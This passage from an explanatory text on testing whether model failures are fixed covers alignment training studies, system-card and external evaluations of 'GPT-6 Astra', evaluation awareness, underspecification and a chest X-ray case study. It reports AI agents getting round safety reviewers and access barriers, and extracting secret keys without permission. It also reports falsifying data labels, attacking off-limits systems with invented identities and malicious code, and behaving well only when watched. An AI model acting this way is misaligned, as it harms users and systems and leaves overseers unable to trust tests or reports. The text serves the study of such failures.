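where p measures how far a query's internal representation points in the harmful direction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Within 200 training steps, search safety was back at its original level, with little effect on accuracy and without any harmful training examples.

As a check, the researchers used a random direction instead, and safety did not recover. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because no training query pointed in the random direction, so the penalty never applied. A more serious limitation is that they evaluated the repair with the same test that revealed the problem. They leave open whether the repair would withstand attacks aimed at the penalty.

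Later training doesn't always do this much damage. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 84% of the safety gains survived when agents were then trained to be more helpful, contrary to its initial hypothesis that most would be lost. The results may differ from those of Yang and colleagues partly because they tested harmful requests, while the agents in this study handled legitimate requests that carried risks.

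### When good behaviour spreads

OpenAI has tried two ways of making good behaviour more general, with very different results. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training, and none received safety training.

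On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the three copies ranked as expected. On most chat tests, the two sets of documents led to similar scores. On agent tests, the copies' average scores did not differ significantly. These tests included part of a suite by Schoen and colleagues (2025), which measures how often a model acts covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming. The documents changed the copies' answers to questions about AI behaviour but had little effect on their behaviour in other settings.

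Rewarding good behaviour directly worked better. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model partly on conversations designed to call for 15 traits, including honesty, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model generated these conversations, which made up 5% of the training data and covered 12 fields such as health, law and engineering. In an engineering conversation, a good response might be to introduce a risky software update in stages. A comparison model had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

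The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 tests, which were either built independently or built by OpenAI for other purposes. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

Overlap between the topics in training and testing doesn't seem to explain the gains. A model trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health tests. Another, whose added conversations were all about health, improved on 17 of 19 tests about other things, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, which still leaves a lot of cheating. A habit tied to medical conversations would not produce that improvement.

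Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared the scores of OpenAI's models on many alignment tests. If a single disposition governed all of the behaviour, models that did well on one test should do well on the others. The average correlation between tests was only 0.107, which is higher than chance would produce but low enough to suggest that each test measures much that the others don't. The models trained on the traits were also more resistant to harmful prompts and to later harmful fine-tuning, although the researchers have not isolated the reason.

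Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports another repair that worked beyond the setting in which it was developed. AI agents searched for ways to reduce failures such as deception. Their best method for reducing deception also made the model safer in a separate audit of multi-turn conversations, and it also worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

### Tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and described it as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these rates of unwanted behaviour in tests run without the safeguards that normally surround the models.

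| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic safety reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended harmful outcome in office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
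| The same, with a policy on when to ask for confirmation | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI ran the hacking test after its agents, working on problems from the same benchmark, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI planted an easier target outside the assigned one and checked whether the model would attack it when the real task proved too hard.

A test is weak evidence of generalisation if the model has trained on the same situations. On September 9, OpenAI revised the card to clarify whether Astra had done so. OpenAI had built the tests with the safety reviewer and the warnings after Astra's training ended. It had not built training exercises to match the hacking test, but Astra's training had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. OpenAI also warns in the revised card that finding no failures in these tests does not establish that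 Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere. On September 22, OpenAI added results from updated versions of some of the tests.

A broader comparison used 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI kept each conversation up to its last turn and had both models continue from there, with another language model simulating the tools' responses. An automatic monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

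Astra received 34 flags at level 3, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Neither received any at level 4. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Astra also had fewer flags for minor misbehaviour (13.6% of tasks, compared with 19.5%), but more for searching for passwords and other credentials. In one severe case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages without asking permission.

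### Evaluation awareness

Training can make a model misbehave less in tests by making it better at recognising them. This is a problem for any training meant to stop models from scheming. If such training reduced covert actions in Schoen and colleagues' tests, the model might have become less inclined to act covertly, or it might only have learned when someone is likely to be checking. OpenAI raises the same possibility about training on documents that describe AI behaviour.

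In the Codex simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

Astra probably said it recognised a test too rarely for this to explain the difference. Suppose recognising a test had prevented every severe action in 9.6% of the tasks, and Astra had behaved exactly like Sol in the rest. If severe actions were spread evenly over the tasks, Astra would have received about 66 flags, rather than the 34 it did receive. For test recognition to explain the whole reduction, Astra would have had to recognise more than half the tasks as tests, mostly without saying so. That share could be smaller if the tasks that most invited misbehaviour also looked most like tests.

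The simulation was fairly but not perfectly realistic. When a judge model had to pick the real continuation of a task from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time (50% would mean it could not tell them apart). However, the judge was Sol, and Astra may be better at detecting such differences. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, which makes a low number of flags less reassuring.

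Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, evaluated a nearly final version of Astra for three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified none in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm false labels would cause. However, its outputs referred to being tested in 41.1% of samples across Apollo's tests, and in 50.6% at OpenAI's maximum reasoning-effort setting. Because of these references and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that Astra was either aligned or misaligned.

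The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Its methods included inventing identities to deceive developers and trying to slip malicious code into their software. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. AISI found no sabotage in separate tests in which Astra assisted with AI safety research.

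Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. AISI notes that if Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets weren't real, the results would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in real use. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before they acted, so this reasoning isn't necessarily harmless. Evaluation awareness can therefore distort a test by making a model behave better, because it expects to be graded, or worse, because it believes that nothing real is at stake.

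Critics of OpenAI's claims argue that the planted target in the hacking test was easy to recognise, and that Astra could have recognised it without saying so. They also point out that misbehaviour fell to zero in tests related to the Hugging Face incident but fell less in more realistic ones, as they would expect if OpenAI had corrected particular weaknesses one at a time. Some consider a sudden fall to zero more worrying than a partial one, because a model that misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it would also score zero wherever it was certain to be caught.

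These objections are strongest against the results of zero. They explain less well why harmful outcomes in office work fell by four-fifths, or why severe flags halved in tasks taken from everyday work. AISI's results are also evidence against the idea that Astra behaves well whenever it suspects a test, since it often suspected one and attacked anyway. A general improvement and a set of narrow corrections could both have contributed, and the published results don't show how much each did.

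## Testing whether a failure has been fixed

A fix, a patch and a mask can all lower the error rate on a team's usual test. The team can't use that test to tell them apart, because many different models get the same score on it and ordinary training doesn't favour the one the team wants.

### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

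β − 1/D,

where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 if β = 0.4 and D = 5, and also if β = 0.3 and D = 10. But each infected person infects two others in the first case and three in the second, so the share of the population infected at the peak is about 15% in one and 30% in the other. More early case counts would not settle which is right. A study of how long patients stay infectious would.

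Large neural networks that score almost the same on ordinary tests can differ much more on altered inputs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights. The networks' accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

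In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions' ratings correlated with people's ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other occupations. The correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. The more accurate versions relied on gender only slightly more, if at all, so high accuracy did not require this shortcut.

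A single retrained model may pass a test by luck. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports three runs of a method that trains a language model on its own majority-vote answers, all scored on the same 175 problems. In the first run, the model learned to solve 20 problems and lost the ability to solve 11. It gained 19 and lost 29 in the second run, and gained 18 and lost 24 in the third. A team that had tried only the first seed would have reported progress, even though the other two seeds led to a net loss.

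### The checks, from cheapest to slowest

D'Amour and colleagues also found that a model's result on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of its result on another, so a team needs several kinds of check.

The test can start with new cases of the same failure that nobody has used for training or for choosing between versions. A patch will fail on these cases, but a mask like the one on ward A will pass if they come from the same source. The old model should fail on them, since otherwise the test can't detect a repair. The team should also run the test on a model retrained for just as long on ordinary data, because any retraining changes many answers. Pairs of the 50 ResNets disagreed on an average of 16% of ordinary photographs, so some old failures will be corrected by chance.

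The next check is to vary only the suspected cause. D'Amour and colleagues did this with 15 networks that predicted kidney injury and scored similarly on held-out records. They shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell by different amounts across the networks, and when two networks differed only in random seed, the patients whose decisions changed were mostly different for each. If a repaired model's output still changes when only the suspected cause does, the model is still using it. An unchanged output is weaker evidence of a fix, because the failure may have a second cause or the edited input may be unrealistic. An irrelevant edit of the same size shows how much of any change comes from the editing itself.

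Testing a model on data from places or periods kept out of both training and model selection can reveal that a failure was only masked on data from the original source. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the seed. Two of them gave similarly accurate probabilities on the four camera types used in training, but probabilities that differed clearly in accuracy on a fifth. Even with many patients, a test at one new hospital covers only one new site. A bad result there may also come from a new difference rather than the original failure, and the attribution methods described earlier can help identify such a difference.

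Repeating the retraining with several seeds shows whether the method works reliably or just happened to produce one good model. If half of all seeds led to a failing model, five successes in a row would happen only 3% of the time. But five successes out of five are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that fails for up to 45% of seeds. The method's reliability matters most to a team that will retrain again. The team still has to test the exact model it will deploy, whatever the results from other seeds.

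The team should then count errors by subgroup and list the negative flips. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, an update fixed 50 errors and introduced 30. If the two models were equally good, each of these 80 changes would be equally likely to be a fix or a new error, and at least 50 fixes would occur about 2% of the time. Comparing the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples would give about 10%, so testing both models on the same cases provides stronger evidence. The test still doesn't show whether the 30 new errors matter more than the 50 that were fixed.

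The last check is a staged release. The new model first runs alongside the old one without affecting users, and then serves a randomly chosen share of them. Only live use shows how people respond to the model and whether its predictions change the outcomes. But a staged release is the slowest check, and a small one may miss effects that appear only at full scale, as in the share-price example.

### How much a clean result proves

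Suppose a repaired model handles 300 new cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. At 95% confidence, the team can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. For n clean cases the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

According to *R-BED* (2026), an upper limit of 10% on the failure rate requires 29 trials without a failure, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. One failure among the 300 cases would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

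A test with no failures is stronger evidence of a repair if the old model failed often on the same kind of case. If the old model failed 40% of the time, an unrepaired model would pass ten cases in a row only 0.6% of the time. If it failed once in 1,000 cases, an unrepaired model would pass 300 in a row 74% of the time.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses this as a ratio. If a test finds a failure with probability q₁ when the problem remains and q₀ when it is gone, n clean trials multiply the odds that the problem remains by

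[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

If a test triggers the failure in 90% of trials on a faulty model (q₁ = 0.9) and 10% on a sound one (q₀ = 0.1), one clean trial divides the odds that the model is faulty by nine. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same evidence takes about 4,400 clean trials. A few well-aimed stress tests can therefore provide more evidence than thousands of random cases. An attack that succeeds equally often against sound and faulty models provides no evidence when it fails, however high its usual success rate.

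Related cases also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns against counting pages from one bank statement, or invoices from one supplier's template, as independent trials. If 300 readings come from 30 patients, and each patient's readings succeed or fail together, the limit is about 10% instead of 1%.

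Passing a test for a known failure also does not show how many other kinds of failure exist. A classical method estimates the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases examined. If six kinds each appeared once in 300 cases, the estimate would be 2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the same count to calculate an upper limit on this chance, and the limit remains valid however long testing continues.

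### When a test starts to guide training

A test becomes less reliable once its results influence the model, but how much less depends on how the team uses them. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure this effect. In each comparison, they trained models with 30 different settings, such as the learning rate, and chose the best using either separate validation data or the test set. On CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, the two methods led to the same test score in 48% of comparisons, nearly always because they picked the same model. In most of the main experiments, choosing on the test set raised the score, on average, by less than the ordinary variation between runs. Training directly on the test cases, however, raised scores to between 98.9% and 100%.

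Many rounds of changes make a test less reliable than one choice among 30 settings does, because each round builds on what earlier rounds revealed about the test. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed changes to a program that classifies forest cover, with up to eight proposals in each of 200 rounds. Every decision about which changes to keep relied on the same set of cases. Under some existing rules for accepting changes, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not improvements when tested on 50,000 separate cases.

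Their own method accepted no false improvements, and its final model was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. The language model receives only the list of accepted changes, and the evidence required for acceptance increases as the search goes on. If the method tests one proposal per round and limits the overall chance of any false acceptance to 5%, the first proposal gets an error allowance of 1.25%. The tenth gets about 0.00003% if three earlier ones have passed. By then, collecting a fresh test set may take less work than gathering the evidence needed to keep using the old one.

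Training on cases that resemble the test can cause a similar problem without using the test itself. Anthropic found that training a model on situations like those in a test can suppress misbehaviour there but may not carry over to other situations. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that training on honeypots, or on examples that superficially resemble them, might increase evaluation awareness. (Honeypots are test situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving.)

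A team can protect itself by waiting until the model is final to write or collect some of its tests. People outside the training team should write them from a description of the suspected cause, without copying the known failures, and report only whether the model passed. If it fails and the team changes it in response, those cases become development data, and the next version needs a new set. The tests should also check for the opposite error. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers systems that developers have already tuned to pass a test that allows no failures. If that test counts only missed sick patients, the easiest way to pass is to flag everyone.

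### Whether the old behaviour is still there

A model may stop showing a behaviour while keeping the ability behind it. One test is to train it slightly in the opposite direction and see how quickly the behaviour returns. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used this test on small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists. After one version of this training, the removal was complete by the measure of an automatic classifier, which found twists in 12% of stories, the same share as for a control model pre-trained without any stories containing twists.

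The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the first model's stories had twists, compared with 31% of the control's, but after 3,000 steps the shares were 75% and 81%. Any capable model can learn the behaviour eventually, so only learning it faster than the control suggests that the old ability survived. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests very small samples of stories. But training loss also fell much faster than in the control, which supports the same conclusion. In a simpler counting task, removing just 5 to 15 neurons sometimes restored an ability that fine-tuning had seemed to erase.

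Ordinary prompts can completely miss a failure that training has only masked. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a model trained to forget certain material. Special prompts and reduced numerical precision recovered almost none of it, with scores of 0.03 or less, but brief retraining brought the score back to 78.2, less than a point below the original. Retraining on the forgotten material could have taught it to the model again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining models on some of the facts they had been trained to forget and testing them on others that couldn't be inferred from the first group. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

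Slow relearning does not prove removal either, because a badly damaged model also relearns slowly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) therefore compares internal changes related to the forgotten material with changes elsewhere in the model.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) adapts the idea to behaviours that appear only in situations the tester can't anticipate. The tester trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small random share of the trainable parameters change, typically 3% to 25%. This is often enough to bring out the behaviour if the model already has it, while a model without it needs more parameters or more training. If too many parameters can change, both kinds of model learn the behaviour and the difference disappears.

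The researchers first tested five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody was reviewing their answers, each paired with a control. Ten kinds of prompt attack couldn't distinguish the models from their controls, but the new method did so for all five pairs. The researchers also screened 13 models from an outside collection and kept the seven whose hidden behaviour was clear enough when triggered. The method distinguished all seven from the ordinary model they were based on. They also tested for a behaviour that nobody had planted, an open Qwen model's tendency to claim falsely that it had run code. With 5% of its parameters free to change, the model reached 64% of the score it reached with all of them free, compared with 0% for two behaviours it wasn't known to have.

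These counts don't give a hit rate or a false-alarm rate, and Kane and colleagues say they have not established either. Even if the 12 successes were a random sample, they would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 22%. The method also needs examples of the suspected behaviour, so it can't find a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

A repair that leaves the underlying ability in place may be good enough if nobody will train the model again and the behaviour never appears in use. But if customers can fine-tune the model, or the developer plans further updates, the behaviour could return without anyone intending it.

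Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, can suggest where to look. Jain and colleagues trained simple classifiers on their models' internal activity and could often still read off the answer to the old task. But information inside a model need not affect its output, as with the X-ray models that encoded a patient's sex. Changing the model is more informative than reading its activity. When Jain and colleagues removed a few neurons, the old ability returned. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript. For now, a team will usually learn more by making the edit and observing the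 result.

### A case from start to finish

Suppose a model detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It misses 5% of them in patients with a chest drain and 40% in patients without one. The team suspects that the model is using the drain as a shortcut, but collapses in untreated patients may also be smaller and harder to see. To find out, the team digitally removes the drain from 300 images of treated patients. The model now misses 38% of the collapsed lungs in these images. Erasing an equally large patch elsewhere raises the miss rate only to 6%, so the drain explains most of the difference between the two groups.

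Before any training, the team decides that, to pass, the new model must miss fewer than 10% of collapsed lungs in patients without drains, and false alarms must not rise by more than 1 percentage point. It also blocks its own access to the records from hospitals C and D. It then fine-tunes the model on 600 X-rays from hospitals A and B, all of patients without drains and half showing collapsed lungs. On validation images, the model misses only 6%.

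The table shows what the team could find next.

| Test | Old model | Fix | Patch | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: collapsed lungs used in fine-tuning | 40% | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Missed: new patients without drains, A and B | 40% | 6% | 37% | 6% |
| Missed: treated patients, drain edited out | 38% | 6% | 36% | 35% |
| Missed: new patients without drains, C | 41% | 7% | 39% | 38% |
| False alarms: healthy emergency patients, A and B | 4% | 4% | 4% | 31% |

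The results match the last column. The fine-tuning images of collapsed lungs came from the emergency departments, whose X-rays carry a printed label, while the healthy images came from routine appointments. The model learned to treat the label as a sign of a collapsed lung. X-rays of new emergency patients at A and B also carry the label, so the most obvious retest seemed to succeed. To confirm this explanation, the team pasted the label onto healthy patients' routine X-rays, and false alarms rose from 4% to 29%.

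For the second attempt, the team crops out the labels and adds healthy emergency patients to the training images. Hospital C's results have now influenced the training, so the final test uses hospital D. The new model misses 18 of 300 collapsed lungs in patients without drains there (6%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 9%). The old model misses 117 of the same 300. False alarms stay at 4%, and editing the drain out of an image no longer changes the model's results much.

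The team repeats the training with four other seeds. Three of the resulting models miss between 5% and 8% at hospital D, but one misses 14%. The model that passed can go forward, but the team can't assume that next month's version will pass too.

Among 1,000 treated patients with collapsed lungs, the new model detects 15 cases that the old model missed and misses 40 that the old model detected. This net loss of 25 is too large to be due to chance. The team accepts it because doctors have already diagnosed these patients. The new model also misses two of the nine children in the test. Nine cases are too few to judge its performance, so the hospitals don't use it for children yet.

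The new model then runs silently for two months, and the team has radiologists read every X-ray without seeing either model's output. They find 80 collapsed lungs in patients without drains, of which the old model missed 31 and the new one 6. Checking a random sample of the images the new model clears would have been a poor test, because misses are rare even with a bad model. If 1% of patients without drains have a collapsed lung and the model misses 40% of those, only about 0.4% of the cleared images are misses. A sample of 300 would contain none about 30% of the time, even with the old model.

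The hospitals first use the new model on randomly chosen days so that the team can compare patients' outcomes with and without it. The team repeats the drain-removal test on every later version, in case further training brings the shortcut back.
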